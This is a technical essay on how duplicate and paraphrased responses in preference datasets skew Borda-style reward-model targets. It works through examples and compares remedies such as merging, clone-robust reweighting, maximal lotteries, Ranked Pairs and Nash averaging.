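**An auditor can find duplicates by grouping the responses twice, once by meaning and once by style.** For meaning, *NoveltyBench* has a usable criterion, which is that two responses differ if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. For style, the auditor can use length, format and tone. People can make the two judgements separately. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), three annotators rated each of 90 response pairs for overall similarity, and in a second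 round for similarity of meaning and of form. An auditor can copy that design to check a sample of the groupings.

**Score every response under two sets of weights.** For a group G, write P(y ≻ G) for the average rate at which annotators prefer y to the members of G. The score of y is then

s(y) = Σ w(G) · P(y ≻ G), summed over all groups.

w(G) is the group's share of draws in the raw pool and 1/k in the comparison pool with k equal groups.

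An evaluator can measure the effect of duplicates by adding paraphrases of one group at a time to the pool and recomputing the targets. The first round is a calculation that gives each hypothetical paraphrase the win rates of its group. The second round uses real paraphrases and fresh labels.

**Report the smallest added weight that changes the winner**, and the group that it belongs to.

Now suppose the pool for the twenty annotators' prompt has ten responses: three wordings of A, two of B and five of C. Within each group, the wordings have the same win rates and tie with each other.

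| Pool | Shares of A, B and C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 30%, 20%, 50% | 0.570 | 0.595 | 0.420 | B |
| Equal groups | 33% each | 0.567 | 0.550 | 0.383 | A |
| Raw, plus three paraphrases of A | 46%, 15%, 38% | 0.554 | 0.550 | 0.415 | A |

B wins in the raw pool and A wins when the groups have equal shares, so the winner on this prompt depends on how often C appears. More labels will not settle which response should win, because the win rates are the same in every row. The developer has to decide whether the target should reflect C's 50 percent share.

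The injections would be worth running even if both pools had picked the same response, because equal weighting tests only one of many alternative pools. Here, adding paraphrases of C to the raw pool only strengthens B's lead. Adding paraphrases of A or B weakens it, because A does better than B against both, and A draws level with B at an added weight of 20 percent. In a pool of ten responses, that weight equals two and a half paraphrases, so the third one changes the winner. Starting from equal groups, only paraphrases of C can displace A, at the added weight of 10 percent found earlier. If no group's paraphrases can displace the winner at any weight, clustering on that prompt doesn't change which response ranks first.

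How safe a 20 percent margin is depends on how much the shares vary by chance. If a model gives C exactly half the time, a pool of ten samples will contain three or fewer Cs in about 17 percent of draws, which puts A ahead of B. It will contain exactly four in another 21 percent, which produces a tie. So B would fail to win outright in about 38 percent of draws, even with the same model, annotators and settings. In a pool of a hundred samples, C's share would fall to 40 percent or less in only about 3 percent of draws.

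Grouping by style helps to locate the cause. Suppose eight of the ten responses are bulleted lists and two are prose, one a version of B and the other a version of C. Giving the two styles equal weight gives each list a weight of 1/16 and each prose response 1/4. C's four lists and one prose response then add up to 50 percent, as before, and B still wins. B is ahead because the answer C is repeated, and balancing the formats would not correct this. On another prompt, the cause could be the repeated format instead of the repeated answer.

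A paraphrase can have the same content as the original response and still not be a duplicate, because annotators may judge it differently. Suppose someone rewrites C more fluently, and annotators now prefer B to the new version at a rate of 0.60 instead of 0.75. Since A also beats C at 0.60, the rewrite gives B no advantage over A, and adding many copies of it would not put B ahead. Grouping responses by text therefore finds only candidate duplicates, which have to be confirmed by comparing their win rates.

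Retraining the reward model on the pool with the injected paraphrases is also worthwhile, because the network's shared parameters can shift its ranking more or less than the calculation predicts. Two training runs on identical data can also produce different winners if their random seeds differ. An auditor should therefore first train the model on the original pool with several seeds, and count only changes larger than the variation among those runs.

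### Choices that can reverse the verdict

In the example, A wins when the three correct groups are weighted equally, but grouping errors in either direction would hide this. If the embedding places A and B so close together that the clustering merges them, equal weighting gives half the pool to the merged group and half to C. B then wins, as in the raw pool, and the audit detects no effect of frequency. If the clustering instead splits C in two, each of the four groups gets a quarter of the pool, so C again has half and B wins again.

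Errors of this size are easy to make. At a similarity threshold of 0.8, between a fifth and a third of the pairs that Schaeffer and colleagues examined with different ideas would count as duplicates. If a response joins a group whenever it is close to any one member, most of a pool can merge into one group. The choice of clustering method matters as much. On 2,150 of the original responses about time, one standard method found 42 clusters, another found 5, and a third suggested 4. Equal weighting would give each cluster about 2 percent of the pool's weight with 42 clusters and 25 percent with 4.

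A language model can instead group responses based on their text, as in the count of metaphors. This avoids the geometry of embeddings, but the groups then reflect the labelling model's biases. Some responses also fit no single group. Of the 750 responses in the count of metaphors about time, 132 offered several metaphors. The *NoveltyBench* classifier, trained on 1,000 pairs that its researchers labelled by hand, agreed with people on 79 percent of a test set. Its grouping procedure compares each new response with one random member of each existing group and stops at the first match, so the order of the responses can affect the result. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that no one has yet validated a measure of similarity in meaning on the kind and quantity of text to which researchers now apply it.

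Without a validated measure, an auditor can run the whole calculation with two embeddings and a range of thresholds, have people check the pairs near each threshold, and report every threshold at which the winner changes. A result that holds from 0.75 to 0.90 is more trustworthy than one that appears only at 0.82.

The 750 metaphors contained 37 different images, 23 of which appeared in fewer than seven responses each. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of responses, but weighting every image equally would give it under 3 percent of the weight, the same as an image that occurred once. I would therefore treat equal weighting as a stress test and repeat it with a minimum group size.

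The number of labels is the hardest constraint. If the twenty annotators are a sample from a larger population and different people label each pair, then with 20 labels per pair, the standard error of A's lead over B under equal weights is about 0.088, roughly five times the lead itself. The estimated lead would have the wrong sign more than 40 percent of the time. Reducing the standard error to half the lead would take about 2,200 labels on each of the three pairs. With an ordinary dataset, the right conclusion about a lead this small is that the two responses are too close to call. A lead ten times as large would need about a hundredth as many labels.

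Existing datasets seldom have this many labels and responses. MultiPref, as *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it, has 5,323 prompts, 10,461 distinct responses and four annotations per comparison. With about two responses per prompt, there is no third answer whose duplicates could matter. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 labels per pair, but on ten pairs per prompt, enough to compare five responses with one another. The Community Alignment dataset from Zhang, Milli and colleagues has at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts. Most audits will therefore need new labels, on fewer prompts and with one or two representatives of each group. With one representative from each of six groups, there are 15 pairs, so 200 labels per pair means 3,000 labels per prompt.

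When each response appears in only one comparison, Procaccia and colleagues suggest pooling the labels of similar responses and treating each cluster as a single alternative. This makes better use of sparse data, but any grouping errors affect the win rates.

Filling in missing comparisons with the existing reward model's predictions defeats the audit if that model is a Bradley–Terry model, because its predictions give the same ranking in every pool. A model that predicts each pair directly, without first giving each response a single score, doesn't have this problem, but it may still be unreliable on the comparisons that matter most. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models and language-model judges agreed less with human ratings on responses of similar quality and on those that divided annotators.

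Fresh labels on injected paraphrases can also mislead. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study developers who enter copies of one model on a public leaderboard. They prove that copying can help a developer even if all users share the same tastes and choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. In that setting, copies could not change the ranking if votes were unlimited. With limited votes, each copy gets its own random draw of wins and losses, and the developer benefits from the luckiest one. They call this the lottery-ticket effect. If the scores of four copies have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.05, the best score will overstate the true score by about 0.05 on average, three times A's lead over B.

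When a new winner appears after an injection, the cause may be chance in the labels or the extra weight given to C. To separate the two, an auditor can average the labels over all the copies in a group, report the winning group instead of the winning text, and then collect more labels. The effect of chance shrinks as labels accumulate, while the effect of the extra weight stays the same size. Resampling the annotators with replacement and rerunning the audit each time will show how often each response wins under each pool. It's better to resample whole annotators than single labels, because one person's labels tend to be correlated.

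### When frequency is information

Someone who favours the raw pool could accept every number in the audit and still object to weighting the groups equally. If C makes up half of the current model's answers, then half of the comparisons that matter are with C, and the score of a response that does well against C is justified. On this view, merging the copies discards information about how often the model gives C.

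The objection is right when the goal is to measure a win rate against a deployed model. Suppose a company plans to replace a model whose answers have the shares in the raw pool. Users would prefer a replacement that always gave answer B to the old model 59.5 percent of the time, and one that always gave answer A 57.0 percent of the time. The raw shares are appropriate here because they reflect the comparisons users would actually make, while giving the groups equal shares would describe a model that nobody uses.

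The argument is weaker when the developer uses the score to train a model. Suppose training on the raw pool moves the model from C towards B, and the developer draws the next pool from the new model. Once C's share falls below 40 percent, A scores higher than B, which reverses the previous round's result even though the annotators' preferences have not changed. B's earlier advantage came from being compared with the output of a model that training then replaced. C's share in the old pool is a poor guide if the developer wants the best answer to the prompt rather than the best improvement on the previous model.

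The human comparisons described above suggest that how often models give an answer is generally a poor guide to how often people would, because people's answers vary more than the models' and their preferred values spread more widely. A developer who wants the pool to reflect what people would say therefore needs to collect answers from people. Some answers may still be common among models because people find them natural. Schaeffer and colleagues raise this possibility for the river, which people have used as an image of time since Heraclitus, so a model that keeps producing it may only be reflecting human writing.

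Any answer's share of the pool also depends partly on settings that have nothing to do with users. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests for metaphors, for instance by asking for startling imagery, the share of the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 34 percent of the responses that they could classify. To test for this effect, a developer can rebuild the pool with a different temperature, number of samples or filter, while keeping its purpose fixed. If the winner changes, the raw frequencies are determining the outcome for reasons that the developer never chose. If the pool is supposed to represent deployed behaviour, the developer can also compare its group shares with those in a sample of logged responses. Where the shares agree, there is a good case for keeping the raw weights.

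Weighting groups equally isn't automatically right either, because the result depends on where someone drew the group boundaries, and a very rare answer gets as much weight as a common one. The developer has to decide what the pool represents, whether that is the output of the model about to be replaced, the answers people would give, or the range of acceptable answers, and set the weights to match. In the example, the developer has to decide whether C should have more or less than 40 percent of the pool, and the twenty annotators' labels contain no information about that.

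## Correcting for duplicates by merging, reweighting or resampling

A developer who has decided what the comparison pool should represent can keep the Borda score and change the pool to match. The cheapest way is to merge duplicate responses. Giving responses unequal weights in the training loss takes more work, and collecting a different pool takes the most. In the example of the twenty annotators, any of these succeeds if it holds C below 40 percent of the pool, because A's lead over B depends on nothing else:

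s(A) − s(B) = 0.1 − 0.25 · (share of C).

### Merging copies and paraphrases

A pipeline can find exact copies by comparing strings. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) merges text-identical answers this way in two pools of human-written responses, from the ExplainLikeImFive forum and StackExchange. It also gives every prompt the same total weight, which stops a prompt with many answers from dominating the dataset but doesn't change the shares of the different answers to any one prompt.

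Merging helps only if it changes how much C counts in the loss. Suppose a pipeline detects that two of the four responses in the pool A, B, C, C are the same string and stores them under one name. If it keeps every comparison, C still appears as often as before, and B still wins. The developer has to discard the surplus comparisons, or average the labels for each pair of answers and count each pair once. Averaging makes use of more labels. In the earlier pool with three wordings of A, two of B and five of C, there are 31 pairs of responses that give different answers. At 20 labels per pair, there are 620 labels, and keeping only one wording per answer leaves 60 of them.

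Procaccia and colleagues note that combining the data of responses with identical features is enough to make standard reward-model fitting independent of exact clones. They add that preprocessing can't make it robust to approximate clones, because the definition of robustness has to hold for every tolerance, however small. For example, suppose a clustering step groups two wordings of C, and B beats the first at a rate of 0.80 and the second at 0.70, so B beats the merged response at a rate of 0.75. If someone adds an exact copy of the first wording, the average rises to 0.77. Moving the copy closer can't shrink this change, because the copy is already at distance zero.

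For paraphrases, the developer needs a similarity threshold. If it is too tight, C remains in several groups, and two groups are enough to put B ahead. If it is too loose, responses that differ in important ways are merged and share a single reward. For example, two answers to a medical question might match word for word, except that one gives ten times the correct dose. Their embeddings will probably be close, but any annotator who notices the error will prefer the correct answer. After merging, both have the same reward, so tuning does not favour the safe one. Starting with a tight threshold is usually better, because reweighting can still correct for leftover duplicates, but no later step can recover a distinction lost in merging.

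Annotators' rankings can be used to detect duplicates without an embedding. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) defines two measures of how far a pair of candidates is from being clones. α is the share of voters who do not rank the two next to each other, and β is the average number of other candidates that voters place between them. A pair can score low on α but high on β. If nine of ten voters rank two of a hundred candidates side by side and the tenth puts the other 98 between them, α is only 0.1 but β is 9.8. β is the better guide for the dose example, because a few careful annotators may be the only ones who see the difference.

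Delemazure applied the measures to votes from Scottish local elections, mini-jury deliberations and figure-skating competitions. The closer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely removing one was to change the outcome.

The test can mislead. All twenty annotators rank B and C next to each other, so α and β are both zero, although fifteen prefer B. B and C are clones by Tideman's definition, but merging them would discard the strongest preference in the data. Adjacency is weak evidence when there are only three responses. Delemazure proves that the average of α over all pairs of m candidates is always (m − 2)/m, which is 0.33 for three candidates and 0.80 for ten. A developer should therefore use longer rankings and check that the two responses nearly tie with each other. Most preference datasets contain only pairwise labels, so the rankings would have to come from new annotation.

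### The weighted loss

Merging requires a yes-or-no decision about every pair of responses. Procaccia and colleagues avoid this by keeping all the responses and giving less weight to those in crowded regions. They represent each response as a point in a space S, for instance by its embedding, and define

w(y) = the share of S that lies closer to y than to any other response in the pool,

with ties split evenly. The weights add up to 1. Weighted maximum likelihood then chooses the rewards that minimise

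L(r) = − Σ w(y) · w(z) · P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) · Σ w(y) · r(y)².

The first sum runs over all pairs y and z and the second over all responses. The positive number λ sets the strength of the penalty that keeps rewards finite. If the responses are spread evenly over S, all the weights are equal and the method reduces to standard fitting.

In their illustration, S is a unit square with responses at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The response at (1, 0) sits between the other two and is the nearest response for a quarter of the square, so its weight is 0.25. The others get 0.375 each. They then add a near-duplicate of the third response at (0.9, 1).

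| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-duplicate | – | 0.395 |

The first two responses lose little. The near-duplicate takes most of its weight from the response it resembles, and together the two hold 0.42.

The fitted rewards still rank responses by a win rate, and the derivation is the same as in the unweighted case. At the minimum,

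Σ w(z) · P(y ≻ z) = λ · r(y) + Σ w(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)), with both sums over z.

The left-hand side is the weighted win rate of y, which is its Borda score when w is the comparison pool. The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a response has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher weighted win rate. These results are Theorem 4.2 and Corollary 4.3 in the paper. The weighted method is therefore still a Borda-style target, and whatever follows from the Borda score on a given pool, such as its tendency to favor broadly acceptable responses, applies here too.

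The derivation works for any positive weights, including weights that give each cluster of duplicates the same total weight. In the pool A, B, C, C, that means one third each for A and B and one sixth for each copy of C. A and B then have the same scores as they did without the extra copy of C, so A leads again. Without the penalty, the fitted rewards also return to their original values.

A pipeline can easily apply such weights because the loss is a sum over comparisons, and each term can have its own multiplier. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) also weights the training data of reward models, but does so to train specialised models on noisy preference data from many sources.

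### What the robustness theorem guarantees

By Theorem 4.1, weighted maximum likelihood is robust to approximate clones if there is a constant K such that moving a response by a distance d in S changes any annotator's valuation of it by at most K · d.

A response very close to an existing one takes nearly all its weight from that neighbour, so the other weights barely change. Because valuations change gradually, the two responses also have almost the same win rates, and splitting the weight between them hardly alters the loss. The penalty gives the loss a single, well-defined minimum, and the rewards at that minimum therefore move only slightly. The paper bounds this movement by a constant times the square root of the distance between the two responses.

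The medical example shows how the theorem's continuity assumption can be a problem. If a one-character change alters the dose, valuations change sharply over a tiny distance in the embedding, so K has to be very large and the guarantee is of little practical use. An embedding trained to separate texts by topic does not ensure that nearby responses have similar valuations. Annotators' labels can test the assumption, because responses that are close in the embedding should have similar win rates against the same opponents.

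The theorem also guarantees stability only in the limit, for copies that are close enough, so a less close paraphrase can still change the winner. In the square, suppose A is at (0, 0), B is at (1, 0) and C is at (1, 1), and a paraphrase of C at (0.9, 1) has the same win rates as C. Before the paraphrase is added, C has a weight of 0.375 and A leads B by 0.006. Afterwards, C and its paraphrase have a combined weight of 0.42, and B leads A by 0.005. The weighting still reduces the duplicate's effect considerably, since B would lead by 0.025 if all four responses had equal weight. A keeps its lead only if the paraphrase lies within about 0.053 of C.

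### Uneven shares among near-duplicates

In the square, the original response at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.025, while its near-duplicate has 0.395, about 16 times as much. Moving the two closer increases the imbalance. If the near-duplicate is at distance d from the original along the top edge, the original has a weight of d/4, which approaches zero as d does. But when d reaches zero, the two responses tie everywhere and their weights abruptly change to 0.1875 each.

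Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object to nearest-share weights on these grounds. With perfect data the imbalance matters little, because near-duplicates have almost the same win rates and only their combined weight affects the other scores. With few labels, however, one response's sampling errors can count as if they were the whole group's. An attacker could also add a slightly altered version of an existing response and take nearly all of its weight.

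Their alternative draws a ball of radius r around each response. Each point in the union of the balls contributes one unit, split equally among the responses within distance r of it, and a response's weight is its share of the total. Two responses in nearly the same place have nearly the same ball, so they get nearly equal weights. In a pool of n responses, every weight is at least 1/n².

With r = 0.3, the balls around the three corner responses don't overlap, so each response starts with a third. After the paraphrase of C is added, the four rules compare as follows.

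| Weighting rule | Weight of C | Weight of the paraphrase | Total | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every response | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | −0.025 |
| Nearest share of the square | 0.025 | 0.395 | 0.420 | −0.005 |
| Balls of radius 0.3 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.377 | 0.006 |
| Equal for every cluster | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.017 |

The ball rule depends on its radius, which acts much like a merging threshold. With r = 0.1, the balls around C and its paraphrase overlap less, their total rises to 0.446, and B wins.

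Equal cluster weights do best here because the clustering in the example is correct by assumption. Berriaud and Wattenhofer point out that hard clusters lack smoothness. If a slight edit moves a response across the threshold, C's group splits in two and C's total jumps from a third to a half. They suggest softening this jump with hierarchical clustering, which groups points at many scales at once. In the simplest version, a developer computes equal cluster weights at a range of thresholds and averages them. If C forms one group at 70 percent of the thresholds and two groups at the rest, its average share is 0.383 and A stays ahead by 0.004.

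Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that no weighting rule can meet three reasonable requirements at once: symmetric responses get equal weights, near-duplicates get nearly equal weights, and adding near-duplicates leaves each group's total weight almost unchanged. They give up part of the third and allow the weights near a new duplicate to shift. This concession matters for a Borda-style target because a group's total weight determines which response wins.

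### The "Describe Paris" experiment

The only test of weighted maximum likelihood on text so far is the "Describe Paris" experiment by Procaccia and colleagues. Its simulated annotators had the following preferences.

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

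These preferences have the same cyclic pattern as the counterexample behind their theorem on standard fitting, with romance, art and food in place of a, b and c.

For each comparison in the original dataset, the researchers drew two topics at random from food, art and romance, allowing repeats, and had the model write a description focused on each. They then drew an annotator type and had the model choose between the two descriptions as that type of annotator. The second dataset kept the same annotators but added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, so descriptions about eating made up half of the pool instead of a third. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons.

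The reward models were small neural networks that took the descriptions' embeddings as input, and the researchers averaged the results of 20 training runs. To estimate the weights, they drew 100,000 random points from S and counted how many were closest to each response. Standard fitting put art ahead of romance once restaurants were included. Weighted fitting kept the original order with both versions of S, a unit cube and a smaller region around the observed embeddings.

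The experiment shows that the method can work with a neural network and noisy embeddings, which the theorem doesn't cover. It's weak evidence for anything broader, because it used a single prompt, no human annotators, and a pattern of preferences already known to produce a reversal. The sharp division into topics also makes duplicates unusually easy for an embedding to detect. The experiment compared weighted fitting only with standard fitting, so it can't show whether weighted fitting beats equal cluster weights, which are simpler to compute and explain. The researchers also didn't tune a language model on either reward model.

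### Choosing the space

By Theorem 4.4, the loss with nearest-share weights is the one standard fitting would minimise if the dataset contained every point in S and each unobserved point had the win rates and reward of the nearest observed response. The comparison pool is therefore the uniform distribution over S. The main weakness of these weights is that whoever chooses the boundary of S decides which responses count, and these include points that correspond to no sensible text.

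A lone response near the boundary can get much more weight this way. Suppose S is a line from 0 to 1, with 99 responses spread from 0 to 0.5 and one at 1. The lone response is nearest to everything above 0.75, so it gets 25 percent of the weight, compared with 1 percent under equal weights. If the developer extends the line to 2 and leaves the responses where they are, its weight rises to 62.5 percent.

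Whether this matters depends on what the odd response is. If it's gibberish that loses to everything, both A and B beat it, and its weight shrinks the gap between them without reversing it. But if it's unusual but coherent, and B does better against it than A does, it can put B ahead. In the earlier calculation, 10 percent of extra weight on C was enough to do this, and a single outlier can have more than that. Nearest-share weighting therefore shifts power from someone who floods the pool with paraphrases to someone who writes one strange response. The ball rule limits the effect, because a lone response can never have more than one ball's worth of votes. In the example on the line, with a radius of 0.05, it gets 14 percent.

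A developer can reduce the arbitrariness by replacing the random points in S with real texts. For example, if the pool is meant to represent what people would say, the developer can collect answers from people and weight each response by the share of those answers that are closer to it than to any other response. The weighted win rate still determines the ranking, because that result holds for any positive weights. But the robustness theorem covers only uniform sampling from S.

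Halpern and colleagues describe the theorem as a guarantee relative to a fixed geometry. The theorem reduces the need for exact deduplication, but someone still has to specify the embedding, the distance and the space. The earlier advice to repeat an audit with a second embedding therefore applies to these weights too.

### High dimensions

Text embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and the Paris experiment used 1,500. In a unit cube with that many dimensions, a random point is typically 11 or more units from any given response, while OpenAI's embeddings have length 1 and so are never more than 2 apart. The responses therefore form one small clump far from the random points, and the response nearest to a random point is whichever extends furthest in its direction. Near-duplicates still share the region of points closest to them, which may be why the experiment worked, but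 the size of that region is a poor guide to how many plausible answers they represent.

Balls are a problem in high dimensions because they can overlap very little even when their centres are close. Two balls whose centres are a tenth of a radius apart share about 94 percent of their area in a plane, but only about 5 percent of their volume in 1,500 dimensions. The rule would therefore treat the two responses as almost unrelated and give each nearly full weight. To avoid this, the developer would need either a much larger radius or an embedding with far fewer coordinates.

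Computing the weights is manageable for small pools. Berriaud and Wattenhofer expect exact calculation to be infeasible in general and estimate the ball weights by random sampling. For ten responses, their guarantee of an error below 0.01 with 95 percent confidence requires about 3 million random points per response. This number doesn't depend on the dimension, but it grows roughly with the square of the number of responses.

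In the Paris experiment, 1,000 comparisons of freshly written descriptions produced 2,000 responses, so each response was nearest to only 50 of the 100,000 random points on average. Any response that wasn't nearest to at least one point got a weight of zero and dropped out of the fit.

### What reweighting costs in labels

The theory behind weighted fitting assumes that every pair of responses has been compared often enough to know their win rates. When each response appears in only one comparison, the developer can still multiply that comparison's term in the loss by w(y) · w(z), as in the Paris experiment. This weighting targets the right pool on average, but a few comparisons between rare responses can dominate the fit.

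By a standard rule of thumb, a weighted sample is about as precise as an equally weighted sample whose size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. If A, B and C have 30, 20 and 50 percent of the pool and the developer gives each answer a third of the weight, 1,000 comparisons are as precise as about 760 equally weighted ones, a modest loss. But if one answer makes up 80 percent of the pool, as the river did among metaphors about time, and four others have 5 percent each, giving all five equal weight makes 1,000 comparisons only as precise as about 95.

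Reweighting has nothing to correct within a prompt in datasets such as MultiPref, which have about two responses per prompt. Procaccia and colleagues suggest treating each prompt-answer pair as one response, so that the pool spans many prompts. Annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, so most pairs of these combined responses would have no labels. The researchers expect similar results to hold in that setting but have not proved them.

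### Sampling a more varied pool

A developer who still has labels to collect can avoid most of the loss of precision by balancing the pool first. Generating text costs much less than having people judge it, so the developer can draw many responses, group them, and send annotators the same number from each group. In the river example, a balanced sample would need about a tenth as many labels as a reweighted one for the same precision. Drawing 59 responses gives a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one instance of an answer that the model gives 5 percent of the time.

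Balancing can't add an answer that the model never gives, which is the reason to mix several reference policies. Scores under a mixture are averages of its components' scores, so mixing helps only when some component already ranks A above B. If one model gives C half the time and another gives it 20 percent of the time, an equal mixture contains 35 percent C, and A wins.

The evidence on how much models differ is discouraging. The river was the dominant metaphor for time in Schaeffer and colleagues' study, even though the outputs came from 15 models. Rewording the prompts had a larger effect, and a drop like the one they found, from 48 to about 34 percent, would restore A's lead in the example. They studied the ideas in the outputs, however, so the benefit for a reward model is an inference from the formula.

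Diversity can also do harm if it is imposed when responses are paired. A pipeline might pair responses that are as different as possible to make each comparison informative. Suppose A and B resemble each other in the embedding and C does not. The pipeline would then compare A with C and B with C, but seldom A with B. If it never compares A with B, the fitted rewards relative to C are 0.41 for A and 1.10 for B, so B wins even though 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B. The pool contains equal amounts of all three answers, but the link between rewards and Borda scores also requires the two members of each pair to be drawn from it independently, and here they are not. B overtakes A once comparisons between them are less than three quarters as common as each of the other two kinds. The developer should therefore make the pool diverse and then draw both members of each pair from it independently.

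## Replacing the Borda score with a rule that ignores duplicates

Merging, reweighting and resampling all keep the Borda score and change the comparison pool, so someone still has to decide which responses are versions of the same answer. Some voting rules avoid that decision for exact duplicates, because copying a response doesn't change which answer wins. These rules protect less well against near-duplicates, and they discard information that the Borda score uses.

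### Maximal lotteries

The majority margin of response y over response z is

M(y, z) = P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y).

A lottery is a probability distribution over responses. One lottery beats another if a draw from the first has, on average, a positive margin over a draw from the second. A maximal lottery p is one that no other lottery beats, which means that

Σ p(y) · M(y, z) ≥ 0 for every response z, summed over all y.

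Checking single responses is enough, because the margin against a rival lottery is an average of the margins against the responses in it. Halpern and colleagues credit Kreweras with the idea and Fishburn with developing it systematically.

A maximal lottery is also an optimal strategy in a two-player zero-sum game. Each player chooses a response without seeing the other's choice. If the first player chooses y and the second chooses z, the second pays the first M(y, z). Both players have the same options, so neither can guarantee an average payoff above zero. A maximal lottery guarantees at least zero. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that such a strategy always exists, and linear programming can find one when the pool is finite.

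The twenty annotators have these margins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |

A's row has no negative entry, so always choosing A never loses on average, and any lottery that gives A less than full probability loses to A. The maximal lottery therefore gives A probability 1. A second copy of C adds another column in which A's margin is 0.2, which doesn't change the result. Adding B2 to the 100 annotators' pool, or inferior copies of C to this one, also leaves A with probability 1. In general, a Condorcet winner gets probability 1 whatever else the pool contains.

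The lottery divides probability among several responses when majorities form a cycle, as in the counterexample of Procaccia and colleagues, where a beats b by a margin of 0.28, b beats c by 0.28, and c beats a by 0.10. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so a and c get about 42 percent each and b gets about 15 percent. Adding a copy of c put b ahead of a under the Borda count, but under the lottery the copy only shares c's 42 percent.

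Let c′ be an exact copy of c, so that it ties with c and has the same margin as c against every other response. If we start with a maximal lottery on the original pool and split c's probability between c and c′ in any proportion, the lottery's expected margin against each original response stays the same, and its margin against c′ equals its margin against c. These margins are all at least zero, so the new lottery is also maximal. Conversely, if we start with any maximal lottery on the larger pool and give c the combined probability of c and c′, no margin changes, so the result is maximal on the original pool. Adding copies of c can therefore only divide c's probability among c and its copies.

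Many duplicates are not exact in this sense, because annotators agree about which version is better. Suppose the members of a group have equal margins against every outsider but not against each other. We can then find a maximal lottery by treating the group as a single response and dividing its probability according to a maximal lottery within the group. The division doesn't change how the lottery does against outsiders. The outsiders' part of the lottery does no worse than before against a member of the group, and the group's part can't lose to one of its own members. For B and B2, B gets any probability assigned to the pair because it is the better version.

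This property is called composition consistency. Delemazure explains that it combines independence of clones with a requirement about which of the clones should win. Berker and colleagues found that most well-known clone-proof rules do not have it.

When responses tie exactly, a tie-break that counts responses lets duplicates affect the result again. Suppose A and C tie and both beat everything else. Every mixture of the two is then maximal, and a developer might choose the most even one, which gives each a probability of one half. If someone adds a copy of C, the most even mixture gives C and its copy a combined probability of two thirds.

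### Ranked Pairs

Developers who want one winner instead of a lottery can use Ranked Pairs, which Tideman introduced in the paper on independence of clones. It goes through the pairs of responses from the largest majority margin to the smallest, locking in each majority's preference unless that would create a cycle with those already locked in. The response at the top of the resulting ranking wins.

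For the twenty annotators, Ranked Pairs locks in B over C first, then A over B and A over C, and ranks them A, B, C. In the cycle, it locks in a over b and b over c, skips c over a, and chooses a. A copy of c changes neither winner. Delemazure notes that Tideman's original version could fail independence of clones, and that Zavist and Tideman repaired it in 1989. Ignoring duplicates doesn't make a rule strategyproof, so annotators may still gain by misreporting under Ranked Pairs.

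### Training towards a maximal lottery

A language model can produce far too many responses to list in a table of margins. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to whole policies. It looks for the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that annotators prefer a response from π to one from π′. For a single prompt with a finite pool and no drift penalty, π* is a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues describe how training approaches it by self-play. The policy generates responses, trains to beat opponents taken from its own successive versions, and becomes the next opponent.

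In practice, training also penalises drift from the starting model. With a penalty of strength τ, the equilibrium satisfies

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(s(y) / τ),

where π₀ is the starting model and s(y) is the probability that annotators prefer y to a draw from π itself. So s(y) is a Borda score after all, with the trained model's own output as the comparison pool. That changes what the 40 percent threshold means. B scores higher than A only if the trained model still gives C more than 40 percent of the time. How many copies of C the original dataset contained no longer matters.

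The starting model's frequencies still affect the result through π₀. At τ = 0.05, if the starting model gives A, B and C equally often, the equilibrium gives A about 80 percent of the probability. If the starting model instead gives C half the time and A and B a quarter each, A still gets about 75 percent.

Self-play needs a model of annotators' preferences between any two responses. A developer who reuses the Bradley–Terry reward model from an existing pipeline for this purpose can lose the benefit altogether. Fitted to the pool with two copies of C, that model predicts that B beats A 52.7 percent of the time, so self-play converges on B. The duplicates have already distorted the rewards, and no later rule can remove the distortion. A developer needs a preference model that takes both responses as input and predicts the comparison directly.

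There is little evidence that replacing the Borda score helps in practice. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Borda selection nearly matched the game-theoretic methods, but the pools contained no deliberately added duplicates, so the experiment doesn't test the case where the two approaches should differ most.

### Ratings for models and tasks

Leaderboards have the same problem when they rate whole models. Many use Elo, a rating system from chess that predicts results with the Bradley–Terry formula. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that adding copies of an opponent that a player beats can inflate that player's Elo rating. They proposed Nash averaging as a remedy.

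Nash averaging converts each win rate into log-odds and uses these as the payoffs of a zero-sum game between two players who each pick a model. The equilibrium is a mixture of models that no other mixture beats on average, and each model's rating is its average payoff against that mixture. If several equilibria exist, the method takes the one that spreads probability most evenly.

In their example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99 percent of the time. Simple averaging of the log-odds gives all three a rating of zero. Adding a copy of C changes A's rating to −1.15 and B's to 1.15, although B has not improved. Nash averaging gives every model a rating of zero in both cases, and it splits C's original one-third probability between the two copies.

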